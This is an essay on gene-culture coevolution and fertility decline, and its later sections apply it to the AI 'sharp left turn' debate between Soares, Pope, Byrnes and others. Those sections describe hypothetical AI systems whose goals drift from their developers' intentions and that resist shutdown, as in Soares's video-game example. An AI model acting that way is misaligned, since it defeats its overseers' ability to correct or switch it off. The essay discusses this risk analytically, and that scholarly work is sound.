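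Culture can also easily cancel a rise of 6% per generation. In South Korea, fertility fell from about six children per woman in 1960 to 0.72 in 2023. In France, birth rates began to fall in the late eighteenth century and have not returned to their old level after some eight generations. The French example isn't decisive, because reliable contraception is recent and may have made family size depend much more on the desire for children. Selection probably favours larger families, but there is little reason to expect it to reverse low birth rates within the next century.

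### Is culture replacing genes?

In *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution* (BioScience, 2025), Waring and Wood see a shift from genes to culture, which is a stronger claim than that culture buffers people against selection. They compare this shift to one early in the history of life, when DNA is thought to have replaced RNA as the store of inherited information.

In Waring and Wood's account, people first evolved genes that made them better at learning from others. Genetic and cultural evolution then reinforced each other, as with brain size and toolmaking. Now culture often solves a problem before genes can adapt, which Waring and Wood call preemption. Examples include Caesarean sections, lactase pills and gluten-free foods. Each solution makes people more dependent on the society that provides it, and people are likely to solve any new problem it causes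 through culture too.

They think humans have recently entered this period of preemption but are far from completing the transition, and they accept that genes still play "an overwhelmingly large role in shaping human traits". To track the transition, they propose measuring the variation in a trait that culture explains, as a share of the variation that culture and genes explain together. This share should approach 100% as culture takes over.

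The measure is seriously flawed because it can fall when culture matters more. If everyone in a cold country owns a good coat, coats explain none of the differences in how warm people are, and any remaining differences may be largely genetic. Universal schooling and health care could have the same effect. A low cultural share would therefore not refute the theory, and the measure probably establishes little without a separate estimate of how people would fare if they lost the practice.

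Waring and Wood also predict that selection will increasingly act on groups rather than individuals. The biologists Stephen Stearns and Eörs Szathmáry had already doubted that humans could undergo such a change, Stearns because migration keeps groups from becoming genetically distinct, and Szathmáry because human groups don't last long enough. Waring and Wood reply that groups can keep distinct cultures even while their members' genes mix. This answers the objection about migration, but people still pass their alleles to their own children, so competition between cultures doesn't end selection among individuals.

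Wood told reporters that cultural evolution "eats genetic evolution for breakfast". Nautilus' *Humans Evolving, One Way or Another* (2026) contrasts this claim with the hundreds of selected alleles that Akbari and colleagues found in ancient DNA. Both can be true, since most of the people whose DNA was studied lived long before modern medicine, and culture may have become dominant only recently. Studies of living people are a better test. They support Waring and Wood's claim that culture works faster, because it has changed schooling and family size far more than selection could have. But they also show that people with different alleles still have different numbers of children, even in countries where almost every child survives.

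## When culture spreads against genetic fitness

Over the past 200 years, people in most of the world have come to want small families, even though people with more children usually leave more copies of their genes. A preference like this can spread because people learn from many others besides their parents. In cultural selection, some cultural variants become more common because people copy them more often or keep them longer.

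Cultural evolution requires variation, unequal copying and retention. Hybrid corn, which went on sale in Iowa in 1928, is an example. Farmers could choose between old and new seed, more of them switched to the new than back to the old, and those who switched kept planting it. By 1941 nearly all of them grew it. In *Modeling Cultural Evolution*, McElreath and Henrich (2006) compared its spread with what natural selection would produce if each year were a generation. The new corn yielded 20% more, but a 20% advantage would have spread it far too slowly. It would have needed an advantage of about 50% to spread in 13 years. The corn could spread without its growers having more children than their neighbours.

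People usually invent things with a purpose, which *Beyond social learning* (Singh, Acerbi and colleagues, 2021) discusses as "guided variation". Whether cultural change still counts as Darwinian depends on how broadly one defines "Darwinian", as Nettle (2017) argues in *Hanging On To The Edges*.

### Whom people copy

A norm that lowers fertility can't spread if children learn it only from their parents, but it can spread through peers or elders outside the family. A single teacher, for example, may influence hundreds of pupils.

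Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, describes several biases in what people copy. People may judge a practice on its merits, copy someone visibly successful, or copy someone with prestige, meaning a person others defer to. Copying successful people saves effort, but it can also spread habits that had nothing to do with their success.

People may also follow the majority. A conformist who sees 70% of people doing something is more than 70% likely to do it too. Conformity slows the spread of a new practice while it is rare and speeds it once the practice is common, so adoption follows an S-shaped curve. But such a curve doesn't prove that people copied one another. Nichols, Charbonneau and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural evolution: A review of theoretical challenges*, report an argument by the philosopher Tim Lewens that people learning from their own surroundings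 could produce the same shape.

### A norm that costs its followers children

Suppose that following a small-family norm cuts people's fertility by a fraction c, and that children start out with their parents' norm. While the norm is rare, each follower also converts β other people per generation. Later they convert fewer, because more of the people they meet already follow it. If q is the share of people who follow the norm, lower fertility reduces q by about cq(1 − q) per generation and conversion raises it by βq(1 − q). The total change is about:

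Δq = (β − c)q(1 − q)

The norm spreads whenever β exceeds c. Suppose c is 0.3, β is 0.4, and people who don't follow the norm raise one child each, which is replacement. Ten followers then raise seven children instead of ten, but they gain four converts.

| Converts per follower (β) | Net growth (β − c) | What happens if c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (learned only from parents) | −0.3 | Falls from 50% to 1% in 15 generations |
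| 0.3 | 0 | Stays at the same share |
| 0.4 | +0.1 | Rises from 1% to 50% in 46 generations, or 1,300 years |
| 1.0 | +0.7 | Rises from 1% to 50% in 7 generations, or 180 years |
| 1.8 | +1.5 | Rises from 1% to 50% in 3 generations, or 90 years |

Natural selection against the norm is equally strong in every row. Real birth rates have often fallen within a few generations, so if copying was the cause, β must have been far above 0.4.

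The formula assumes that people mix freely, that nobody gives up the norm, and that births and conversions happen side by side. The last assumption matters when the norm lowers fitness by as much as 30%. If each generation had all its children before making any converts, a rare norm's share of the population would change by a factor of 0.7 × 1.4, or 0.98, per generation, and the norm would slowly die out unless β were above about 0.43. Conformity could also stop a rare norm from spreading.

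A norm can become universal while the population shrinks. If people without the norm had just enough children to replace themselves, and everyone then adopted it, the population would fall to about a sixth of its original size in five generations.

### How genes could push back

Imagine an allele that makes its carriers 10 percentage points less likely to adopt the norm, perhaps because they are fonder of babies. While the norm is common, carriers gain about 0.3 × 0.1, or 3%, in fertility. The allele would then need some 150 generations, or 4,300 years, to go from 1% to 50%. (Relative to the smaller families that most people now have, the gain is nearer 4%, which would shorten the time to about 115 generations.)

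Even the slow norm in the table, with a β of 0.4, would spread much faster than the allele. By the time half the population followed the norm, the allele would have risen from 1% to no more than about 4%. If 90% of people would adopt the norm without the allele, 80% would still adopt it even if everyone eventually carried the allele.

The allele would also have to keep working for thousands of years, which is doubtful because the genetic influences on family size differ so much between populations and periods. Resistance that depended on many alleles could start to increase sooner, but their effects might not last either.

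### Do small families pay off later?

The model assumes that having fewer children reduces genetic fitness. Some evolutionary anthropologists have suggested that it might not, because parents with few children can give each one more, and their richer descendants might eventually have larger families.

In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested this with 13,672 people born in a hospital in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, and all their descendants up to 2009. People from families with one or two children got school marks a third of a standard deviation higher than people from families with seven or more. They were also more likely to enter university and had higher incomes. Weaker advantages persisted as far as the original parents' great-grandchildren.

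But in the study, the number of grandchildren and great-grandchildren people had rose almost linearly with the number of children they had, and no intermediate family size produced the most descendants. This is strong evidence that, at least in modern Sweden, parents who limited their families raised their descendants' status but lowered their own genetic fitness. The result might differ in a country with a weaker welfare state, or after a catastrophe that only rich families survived.

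### Did people copy low fertility?

The Swedish result doesn't show that small families spread by copying. Many behavioural ecologists think people have fewer children because schooling and lost earnings make children so expensive in modern economies. In their view, people weigh these costs for themselves, and copying is just one way to learn about them. Colleran points out that learning about costs this way is hard to tell apart from copying prestigious people, because a successful couple with two children is also useful evidence about what large families cost.

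Copying also doesn't explain why prestigious people began to have fewer children, which most of the cultural models assume. Boyd and Richerson suggested an answer in the 1980s. Far fewer people can become head teachers or run companies than can become parents, and people who delay having children have a better chance of getting such posts. The posts make them more visible, so others may copy their ambitions and end up with small families too.

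Studies of who talks to whom give mixed evidence on whether people learn to use contraception from one another. Colleran reports stronger signs of social influence where birth rates have been falling for some time, as in rural Poland. The Old Order Anabaptists in the United States, who include the Amish, are also suggestive. They have large families in a rich country with low fertility, and they limit outside influence, which would keep β low in the model, but they differ from their neighbours in many other ways.

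*Influences on Communication about Reproduction* (Newson, Postmes and colleagues, 2006) proposes that the decline in fertility began when people started to spend less time with relatives. A mother has a genetic interest in her daughter's children that a friend lacks, so relatives should encourage having children slightly more than friends do. As people moved away for work and school, they heard less of this encouragement. In a model by Newson and colleagues, even a weak bias of this kind has a large effect on norms over a few generations.

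To test for the bias, they asked 379 women, most of them British, to imagine being an older woman whose daughter or friend asks whether to have a baby. The younger woman was either happily married and could easily raise a child, or had a dying husband. When the husband was dying, the odds of favouring pregnancy were about a quarter as high among women playing the mother as among those playing the friend. When raising a child would be easy, the odds were about twice as high among women playing the mother, though that difference could be due to chance.

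The support for the hypothesis is weaker than this suggests. The differences appeared in what the women privately thought the younger woman should do, but not in the advice they wrote for her, and norms can only spread through what people communicate. The experiment gives much clearer evidence that existing norms can strongly affect people's views on having children. When the younger woman planned to raise a child without an acknowledged father, the odds of favouring pregnancy were nearly nine-tenths lower than in the case of the dying husband.

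### Can large families win through culture?

Parents who have many children can pass on their way of life as well as their genes. Kolk, Cownden and Enquist modelled this in *Correlations in fertility across generations* (2014) and found that fertility eventually rises again unless new low-fertility lifestyles keep appearing. People who grow up in large families may resist one such lifestyle but adopt the next.

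A community in which couples average four children will still shrink if more than half of the children leave and nobody joins. *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (2022) therefore warns that high-fertility groups don't guarantee a recovery. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* finds that people in France from larger families still have more children. But after adjusting for social and economic differences, the link was only half as strong for women born in the 1960s as for those born in the late 1920s. Most studies in other rich countries found that the link remained stable or grew stronger.

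### The leash and the price of learning

Edward O. Wilson wrote that genes hold culture on a very long leash, but he expected the leash to keep human values roughly in line with their effects on the gene pool. He and Lumsden later argued for a "tight linkage between genetic evolution and cultural history", as quoted in a critical review in The New York Review of Books. They reasoned, according to Newson and colleagues, that selection would have favoured people who refused to adopt norms that reduced their reproduction.

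Boyd and Richerson reply in *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness* that selection can't produce a mind that learns only what is good for it. A young Aleut hunter needs a kayak that is light, fast and safe in freezing water. He can test one or two changes to the design, but he can't work out the best frame, skins and joints by himself. He does far better to copy experienced hunters' designs. But someone who accepts customs without being able to check them will also accept some harmful ones. Selection still preserves the tendency to learn from others because it can be an advantage on average.

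McElreath and Henrich illustrate part of this argument with a simple model. One behaviour suits present conditions and brings a benefit B. Some people work it out for themselves at a cost C, and others copy a random older person at no cost. In each generation there is a chance u that conditions change and all existing behaviour becomes useless. If genes determine who copies, selection leads to a stable share of people who learn alone:

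L = (B/C − 1) / (1/u − 1)

If learning on one's own halves the benefit of a behaviour and conditions change on average once in ten generations, the share of people who learn this way, L, is 11%. The other 89% copy, although on average half of the behaviour they copy is out of date.

The model explains why gullibility can persist, but not why culture has been so useful. Copying spreads until copiers do no better than people who learn alone, so nobody ends up better off than if copying had never existed. Boyd and Richerson's explanation therefore also requires culture to accumulate, so that copiers acquire things like kayaks that they could never have invented alone.

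Both sides accept that genes influence culture. They disagree about how closely culture must follow genetic fitness, and the history of family size supports Boyd and Richerson's view, at least over a few centuries. Genes may constrain culture more over much longer periods. McElreath and Henrich themselves say that culture can't escape the influence of genes for ever.

### Competition between groups

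Some norms, such as a duty to fight in the group's defence, harm the people who follow them but help their group. In cultural group selection, these norms spread because groups with them do better than groups without them. A successful group may conquer its neighbours, attract migrants or lead other groups to imitate it. Imitation alone can spread the norm without any difference in births or deaths.

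The difficulty is that people who avoid the duty get the same protection at no cost. Suppose following the norm costs each follower k, and a group gains b per member if everyone follows it, with smaller gains if fewer do. Let F be the share of all the variation in the norm that lies between groups instead of within them. A condition that McElreath and Henrich take from the geneticist George Price then reduces to:

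F > k / b

If the cost is 2% and the benefit is 20%, F, the share of variation that lies between groups, must be above 10%. Migration keeps F low for alleles, but F can stay higher for culture because migrants can adopt local customs. In 2009, Adrian Bell and colleagues compared neighbouring countries and found that about 8% of the variation in people's values lay between countries, compared with about 0.5% of the genetic variation. At those levels, a costly norm could spread if the group's benefit were more than 12.5 times the cost, while an allele would need a benefit more than 200 times the cost.

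This shows that cultural group selection can happen more easily than genetic group selection, but not that it has been important. Pinker objected in 2012 that societies don't make copies of themselves as genes do, and that soldiers often risk their lives because rulers pay or force them to. McElreath and Henrich called the key assumption about variation between groups plausible but hardly proven. The process may also be slow. In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used records of warfare in New Guinea to estimate that a custom would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread through groups replacing one another.

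Colleran suggests that competition between countries might also favour low fertility, since countries with fewer children per worker can grow richer and others may then imitate them. Imitation could work much faster than conquest. But nobody has shown that the benefits to a country make up for its people's loss of genetic fitness.

### Do people copy culture or rebuild it?

The anthropologist Dan Sperber disputes that people copy culture at all. A message whispered from person to person usually changes along the way. Sperber argues that learners see or hear only fragments of what others know and fill in the rest themselves. If most minds fill the gaps in similar ways, ideas will drift towards certain forms, called cultural attractors, no matter whom people learn from.

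The Fang of Cameroon and Gabon believe in malevolent ghosts. According to the anthropologist Pascal Boyer, once Fang children learn that ghosts have minds, nobody has to teach them that ghosts can see, want things and hold beliefs. The children infer this from what they already assume about minds.

If Sperber is right, genes can influence culture without any change in allele frequencies, because everyone already has the psychology that fills gaps in what they learn from others. Two generations may also share a belief partly because their minds work alike, so the younger may have learned less from the older than the resemblance suggests.

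Joseph Henrich and Boyd answered in 2002 that selective copying can still determine which ideas spread, provided there is more than one attractor. If there are several and each is strong, nearly everyone ends up close to one of them, and even a weak preference for copying some people over others determines which becomes common. Boyd and Richerson compare the Fang with Californians who believe in angels. Both groups may rely on the same assumptions about minds, but they learned from their neighbours whether to believe in ghosts or angels.

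Cultural selection can work even when people copy imprecisely. In a model that McElreath and Henrich describe, each learner averages the behaviour of two people and makes random errors. Averaging alone would soon make everyone the same, but the errors keep adding variation. If V is the variance in behaviour and ε the variance of the errors, the next generation's variance is (V + ε)/2, so over generations the variance settles at ε. Selective copying can act on the variation that remains.

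Sperber's objection therefore doesn't refute the fertility model, but it suggests another way genes could affect which norms spread. Colleran describes a view, common among evolutionary psychologists, that people evolved to want sex and status rather than a particular number of children. For most of human history, satisfying those desires tended to produce descendants. Where contraception is available and status depends on long education, the same inherited desires can make a small-family norm more attractive.

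## The sharp left turn argument and the rebuttal from cultural transmission

In 2022 Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that studies risks from AI. He takes the gap between human desires and genetic fitness as a warning about AI. Developers train an AI system by repeatedly adjusting it to score better on some measure, much as natural selection adjusted our ancestors to leave more descendants. Soares fears that such a system could also end up with goals its developers never wanted, and that they will find out only once it is powerful.

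### From apes to engineers to AI

The argument has four steps:

1. Selection favoured apes that left more copies of their genes. Hunger and sexual desire did this job, since apes couldn't reason about genetic fitness.
2. Their human descendants became good at thinking in general, and mastered fields in which selection had never favoured skill. People reached the Moon without many generations in which the worst rocket engineers died out.
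3. By then people could understand genetic fitness, but they didn't adopt it as their goal. They kept the old desires and invented condoms.
4. An AI system might likewise master physics, bioengineering and psychology without training for its most impressive feats, while its goals match its makers' intentions only in situations like those it met in training.

The fourth step is the sharp left turn. Soares gives two reasons why an AI's alignment, the match between its goals and its makers' intentions, would fail to keep up with its capabilities. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, but nothing comparable pulls a system towards the right goals. And whatever its goals are, a capable system has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't pursue them once it is off. He imagines a company that trains an AI to let certain characters remove it from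 video games. The training seems to work until the AI becomes capable enough to start avoiding shutdown.

Nate Soares's argument isn't about AI that redesigns itself, since people outstripped other animals without understanding or controlling their own brains. He accepts that developers can foresee problems and adjust their training, which natural selection could not. He also mentions the objection that humans owe their power to culture, but doesn't argue against it.

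### Learning that no longer died with the learner

Pope's reply, which won first prize in an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, centres on culture. In his account, everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and its species improves only through slight changes in its genes. Humans pass some of what they learn to the next generation, which builds on it. Jan Kulveit objected that other animals pass on information too, and Pope answered that the amount they can pass on has stopped growing. Each generation of chimpanzees, for example, might get about the same head start from its elders as the generation before, while each human generation gets a larger one.

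Pope estimates how much this sped up progress:

- A brain makes two updates a second for 20 years, or about 1.26 billion updates.
- One ten-thousandth of what it learns enters culture, which leaves about 126,000 updates.
- Selection makes one update per generation.

Culture therefore advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes. On this account, brains had long acquired vastly more information than natural selection did, but what individuals learned was lost when they died. Progress leapt when some of that learning began to be passed on, and the leap didn't require a sudden improvement in the brain.

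Pope argues that AI training has no such blocked channel. Developers could copy evolution by creating millions of small models, letting each learn for a while, deleting them all and slightly adjusting the design of the next batch. But that would waste nearly all their computing power, so they put most of it into training one large model. They usually train each new model from scratch, but he thinks this wastes little, because each leading model uses several times as much computing power as the last. His point depends on computing power continuing to grow fast. If each model used ten times as much as the last, all the earlier ones together would have used only 11% as much as the newest, but if each used only twice as much, they would have used almost as much as the newest.

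He says that to repeat the human leap, a developer would have to build a learner whose training takes no account of human goals, give it billions of times as much optimisation as the process that shapes it, and let it run without supervision. He compares this to a car company using landmines as hubcaps. Researchers have tried training methods with an inner and an outer level, but with much smaller differences between the levels. One method used 10 to 40 times as much computing power on the inner level, and later work got about the same performance with almost no inner-level computing.

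Pope also rejects the comparison between human desires and an AI's goals. Soares treats people as a system that selection trained in one environment and now behaves differently in another. Pope replies that people alive today didn't grow up in the Stone Age. A child who grows up with ice cream learns to like it through rewards in the brain, just as an ancient child learned to like honey. He concludes that ancient and modern people are separate training runs with different data, so the difference between them doesn't show how a single trained AI would behave in new situations.

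Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, replied in 2023 that this is hardly reassuring. If goals depend so much on the details of training, developers who keep changing their data and methods may keep producing different goals. He has a point, but developers choose what an AI learns from, whereas natural selection had no control over what children ate.

### What the 100,000-fold estimate counts

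The result is only as good as the assumption about how much learning enters culture, for which Pope offers no measurement.

| Share of a lifetime's learning that enters culture | Speed of culture relative to genes |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 126,000 times |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,260 times |
| 1 in 100 million | 13 times |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1.3 times |

He means one in 10,000 to be a cautious figure, but it may not be. At two updates a second, a child who takes three years to learn to talk goes through about 190 million updates and adds nothing to what the community knows. Culture grows only when somebody learns something new and others keep it. Most people in the past may have contributed nothing in their lifetime, or only one small improvement, such as a better way to bind an arrowhead.

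The estimate also counts each generation of natural selection as one step, although selection changes the frequencies of many alleles at once. The ancient-DNA scan of western Eurasia implies more than 3,800 alleles under directional selection. If selection acted on all of them in the same generation, and each change counted as a step, the ratio would fall from 126,000 to about 33.

But the estimate also undercounts the other side, because it includes only one brain, while everyone in a community of 1,000 people is learning, though mostly the same things. A brain update and a small change in an allele's frequency have no common unit, so the choice of how to compare them can change the ratio by a factor of thousands in either direction. Perreault's measurements of artefacts don't settle the question either, because the width of a stone point is weak evidence of what its makers could do.

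Pope's argument requires only that culture changed much too fast for genes to keep up, so he doesn't need the exact number. Industrial machinery appeared nine generations ago, which is enough to establish this for modern technology.

The timing of the leap is a more serious problem. If progress became 100,000 times faster once learning could accumulate, technology should have taken off soon afterwards. Yet stone tools suggest that knowledge was accumulating by about 600,000 years ago, and farming began only about 13,000 years ago. Larger populations, writing and science probably each sped up progress much later. The blocked channel may explain how accumulation began, but it doesn't explain why most of the growth came so late. Human history could contain several accelerations with different causes, some of which might have a counterpart in AI.

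### The premise they share

Both arguments assume that human abilities grew enormously without much further help from natural selection. Soares's argument depends on people having gained skills they were never selected for. Pope, more specifically, describes brains that learned without any intervention from selection, and says that evolution made very few changes to the brain's architecture while culture transformed what people could do.

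Selection can't intervene within one lifetime. If a young woman decides to become a nun, no evolutionary process changes her mind. Over generations, however, selection can change how people learn, by making some alleles more common, and can affect which practices survive. Mowshowitz argues that selection has always limited culture, and did so more effectively when culture changed slowly. Celibate religious orders, for example, stayed small. But he agrees that selection never kept culture fully in line with genetic fitness.

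Whether the premise holds depends on the period.

| Assumption | Last 10,000 years | Preceding two million years |
|---|---|---|
| People gained skills that selection hadn't favoured | True of science and industry | Doubtful for toolmaking and language |
| The brain's architecture hardly changed | Roughly true | False |
| Selection didn't change the learner while culture grew | False, but the known changes are small | Probably false |

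The clearest genetic responses to culture in the last 10,000 years involve digestion and disease. Any known changes affecting the mind were far too small to explain writing, mathematics or rockets. It is wrong to assume that selection did nothing in this period, but correcting that assumption barely affects either argument.

The correction matters much more for the earlier period, when brains roughly tripled in size. Pope describes brains improving smoothly until culture began to accumulate, after which most further gains came from culture. This fits the evidence from stone tools fairly well, since most of the growth in brain size came before tools became complex. It fits the later evidence less well, because brains kept growing after that and kept changing shape for even longer. If culture drove some of this growth, selection was improving the learner while the learner's knowledge accumulated.

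That would make human history more like AI development than he allows, because developers also keep improving their models as the models learn more. It would weaken his case for ignoring evolution altogether. But it wouldn't do much to support the sharp left turn argument, because brains and knowledge growing together over hundreds of thousands of years is not a sudden leap.

The second step of Soares's argument also needs a qualification. Selection never favoured rocket engineers, but it may well have favoured people who could learn difficult skills from others, plan several steps ahead and work in teams, all of which rocketry uses. The gap between what selection shaped people to do and what they later did is therefore smaller than the example suggests. Similarly, it would be less surprising if an AI that had practised learning new subjects mastered another one, and its developers might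 be better prepared.

### Whether the human leap is evidence about AI

Pope concludes that evolution provides no evidence at all for a sharp left turn in AI. Mowshowitz argues that if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, and people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness, we would surely worry less about AI. Since the opposite happened, he says, we must have some reason to worry more.

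In a reply, Pope said that such a world would contradict nearly all his models of how learning processes gain abilities. He thinks the blocked channel made a human leap practically certain, whether or not learning systems generally tend to leap. If so, the human leap is not evidence for or against such a tendency.

The logic is sound, but it requires near certainty about what caused the human leap. Suppose that a general tendency would have made the leap certain. Suppose also that there is an 80% chance that the blocked channel made it certain anyway, and that if it didn't, the leap had only a 10% chance of happening without a general tendency. The probability of the leap without a general tendency is then:

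0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82

The human leap is 1/0.82, or about 1.22, times as probable if the general tendency exists as if it doesn't. Someone who started out 50% confident in the tendency should move to about 55%. This assumes an 80% chance that Pope is right about the cause, which seems rather high given the long delay between the first cumulative culture and modern technology. If the chance is only 50%, the same person should move to about 65%. The leap therefore looks like weak evidence for the tendency, weaker than Soares takes it to be.

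Mowshowitz also thinks Pope's three conditions for repeating the leap are too strict. He argues that an AI could be dangerous without having billions of times as much optimisation as the process that trains it. It would be enough for the AI to be better at the things that matter than whatever was supposed to control it, whether or not anyone built it that way on purpose. Pope replied that the conditions were for a repeat of the human leap, not for every way AI could go wrong. That is fair, but it means avoiding the three conditions isn't enough to make AI safe.

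### When AI does the research

Pope describes two other routes to very fast progress. AI systems could do AI research, or seek out new training data that gives them useful abilities. He expects both to be less abrupt than the human leap and to leave developers time for experiments. To test whether alignment would survive, he lists eight alignment methods and eleven recent technical advances, and argues that none of the advances would ruin any of the methods. He admits that some methods would need adjustment, and that those that depend on a model's internal structure might not carry over to a new design. He thinks the data route is riskier, because a model that keeps learning from the output of earlier models could drift away from human values.

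Mowshowitz objects that both routes closely resemble culture. People also work out better ways to teach one another and create lessons for their children. If many copies of an AI could do research as well as people but much faster, he sees no reason why progress shouldn't speed up by orders of magnitude.

In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). Outsiders can't fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). A doubling is well short of what Mowshowitz describes, though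 it may not be the limit. Pope also points out that a sharp left turn requires both fast progress and a failure of alignment.

### Open-ended learning with much the same brain

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, agrees with Pope that natural selection is a poor model of AI training. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (Byrnes, 2025), he compares the human genome to a program's code and a person's lifetime to a training run. He still expects a sharp left turn, probably over a couple of years rather than in a single training run.

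Byrnes thinks human progress required people to produce and share ideas, select the better ones, and keep building on those without limit. In his view, Pope explains how people share ideas but neglects selection and open-ended accumulation. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, despite receiving no new data. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, also kept improving, but the rules of chess determined which side had won. For most of history, mathematicians had no program to check their proofs. They relied on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether ideas fit together, which improves with practice and also works in subjects such as law and military strategy.

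To explain how goals could go astray, he tells a story about Ev, a demigod who designs human beings 100,000 years ago. Ev wants them to have high genetic fitness, so she gives them brains that learn, along with drives such as a liking for sweet food and an aversion to pain. She tests the design in Africa and it works well. When she returns today, she finds people drinking Coca-Cola, playing video games and taking drugs to reduce their appetite. The drives are the same, but people have invented many new ways to satisfy or suppress them. Developers might be just as surprised by the choices of an AI that kept inventing things.

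The story is also a reply to the idea that the human leap was a single event caused by the opening of a blocked channel. Byrnes is confident that Ev would be even more shocked if she came back after another 100,000 years, because people are still producing, selecting and accumulating ideas.

The story only works if Ev's design stayed the same. He asks readers to assume that 5,000 generations are too few for much evolution, and says in a later comment that people still have basically the same brains as 100,000 years ago. The assumption is false for real populations, because an allele with the median advantage in the western Eurasian scan would go from rare to common in about 1,000 generations. Brain size has stayed basically the same over the past 100,000 years, but brain shape has changed.

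But the story can easily be repaired by having Ev return after 10,000 years, or about 360 generations, instead of 100,000. Human brains changed much less in that time, and she would still be away for nearly all of the history of farming and all of the history of writing, science and industry. The most surprising changes are also the most recent, so the argument for open-ended learning is only slightly weaker.

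In January 2025, Byrnes wrote that publicly available AI models did not yet combine the three ingredients to any significant degree, and that AI had not yet proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture on its own. The second remark is out of date. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that dates from 1991. Since a program can check a mathematical proof, this success doesn't settle whether models have similar judgement in law or strategy. But his description of early 2025 models doesn't show what current models lack.

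Byrnes acknowledges that his comparison is limited, because Ev was away for 100,000 years, while developers can watch an AI, test it and change it as it learns. Pope's third condition, that the learner runs without supervision, depends on the same difference. Optimists add that people can judge outcomes they don't know how to bring about. For example, someone who couldn't make a deadly virus can still tell an AI not to make one. Byrnes replies that people may stop checking each step once AI can do research by itself, and that a motive such as obedience might not last as the AI keeps discovering new options and new ways of thinking about them.

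## Culture as a second selection process in the AI debate

Pope's explanation of the human leap depends on the claim that animals learned a great deal in their lifetimes but passed on almost none of it. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replied that animals pass on much more than DNA. They copy their parents, pick up their microbes, respond to hormones before birth and inherit structures such as beaver dams. Passing on what an animal has learned is so useful that ways of doing it have evolved many times. Kulveit therefore finds it odd that such a large gain was still available to humans.

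Kulveit's main example is mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when a monkey does something and when it watches another monkey do it. They make up about 10% of the neurons in two parts of the monkey brain, and Kulveit thinks they could let a young monkey learn as much from its parents as it is able to. This example is weaker than it looks, because researchers first found the cells in macaques, which imitate rather little, so the cells may have some other function. But his general point doesn't depend on mirror neurons, since birds and apes do learn from one another.

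### A fixed head start or a growing one

Pope answered that the older channels were already carrying about as much as they could. Suppose a species' genes improve its abilities by 1 unit per generation, and learning from elders adds a fixed 50 units. After 1,000 generations, the species has improved by 1,000 units, the same as it would have without teaching. If each generation instead adds 50 units to what it received, the improvement is 51,000 units. In Pope's view, animals have the first kind of culture and humans have the second.

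This fits what archaeologists and primatologists have found, since chimpanzee tools take only a few steps to make and show no sign of getting more complex. But it describes the difference between humans and other animals without explaining it. Kulveit doubts that animals were already passing on as much as they could. He suspects that our ancestors passed on as much as was worth the trouble until some other change, perhaps fire, better cooperation or language, made it worthwhile to pass on more.

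Kulveit compares language to a modem. Old telephone wires could carry far more than a voice, but only once people installed modems at both ends. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, had argued against Kulveit that only symbolic language can carry general knowledge about the world. Kulveit replied that this supported his own case, because language is the sort of innovation that could produce a sudden jump without widening the channel.

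Pope said that he had never tried to explain why humans in particular made the leap, and that a large unused gain was necessary but not sufficient. Kulveit objected that this made the theory easier to defend but obscured its lesson for AI. Kulveit seems right, since Pope's conclusion about AI depends on knowing what caused the human leap.

### A second search

Kulveit suggests that culture began a second evolutionary process, running on brains instead of DNA. This requires people who know a practice to pass it on to more than one other person each, on average. If 100 people know something and each teaches 0.9 others, 12 people will know it after 20 generations, compared with 673 if each teaches 1.1 others. Past that threshold, many brains can try out variations at once, and good variations outlive their inventors. Kulveit credits this process with discoveries such as fire, symbolic communication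 and trade between specialists.

To show how sudden such a start could be, he imagines a world in which reciting a particular string of 128 bits casts a spell that raises fitness by 50%. The string holds about as much information as a 39-digit number, so people could have memorised and taught it all along had they known it. In that world, progress comes as a sudden jump when someone happens to discover the string.

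The archaeological record doesn't look much like the sudden effect of a spell. Stone tools became more complex over hundreds of thousands of years, and a practice that each person teaches to 1.01 others would also spread slowly. Still, the story's logical point is fair, because a species may lack something other than the capacity to transmit information.

Kulveit also argues that we can no longer infer what started human culture by studying living people, because genes have been adapting to culture for some ten thousand generations. Breeders produced most of the differences between chihuahuas and wolves, so the harmlessness of chihuahuas is not evidence that their wolf ancestors were unusually harmless. Similarly, human toddlers copy far better than young apes, but this ability may be a result of living with culture rather than what started it.

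Gene–culture coevolution matters indirectly to the AI debate. The more human genes changed in response to culture, the less researchers can learn about how the process started by comparing people with chimpanzees. Ancient DNA doesn't reach back far enough to settle the question.

Kulveit shares Pope's distrust of strong predictions drawn from human evolution, and he doesn't conclude that AI will leap as humans did. But he thinks AI training may still have large inefficiencies. In 2023 he pointed out that a user could teach GPT-4 something new, open another chat and find that none of it had carried over. This is somewhat like losing what a person has learned when that person dies.

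### Are eight billion people a success?

Soares's argument is also about goals, since people ended up wanting things other than genetic fitness. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Cannell replies that people have done extraordinarily well by the measure of natural selection, which he takes to be roughly the number of copies of human genes. There are 100,000 to 300,000 chimpanzees and about eight billion people. He gives humans a score of more than 10,000, where a typical great ape species scores 1.

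On this view, it hardly matters that some people use condoms. Cannell argues that if intelligence often led species to stop reproducing, we might have found the ruins of other civilisations that died out this way. We haven't, but we also haven't found any other civilisation that kept reproducing, so humans are the only case we have. One commenter replied that the ruins may be missing because intelligent species are rare, not because they seldom stop reproducing.

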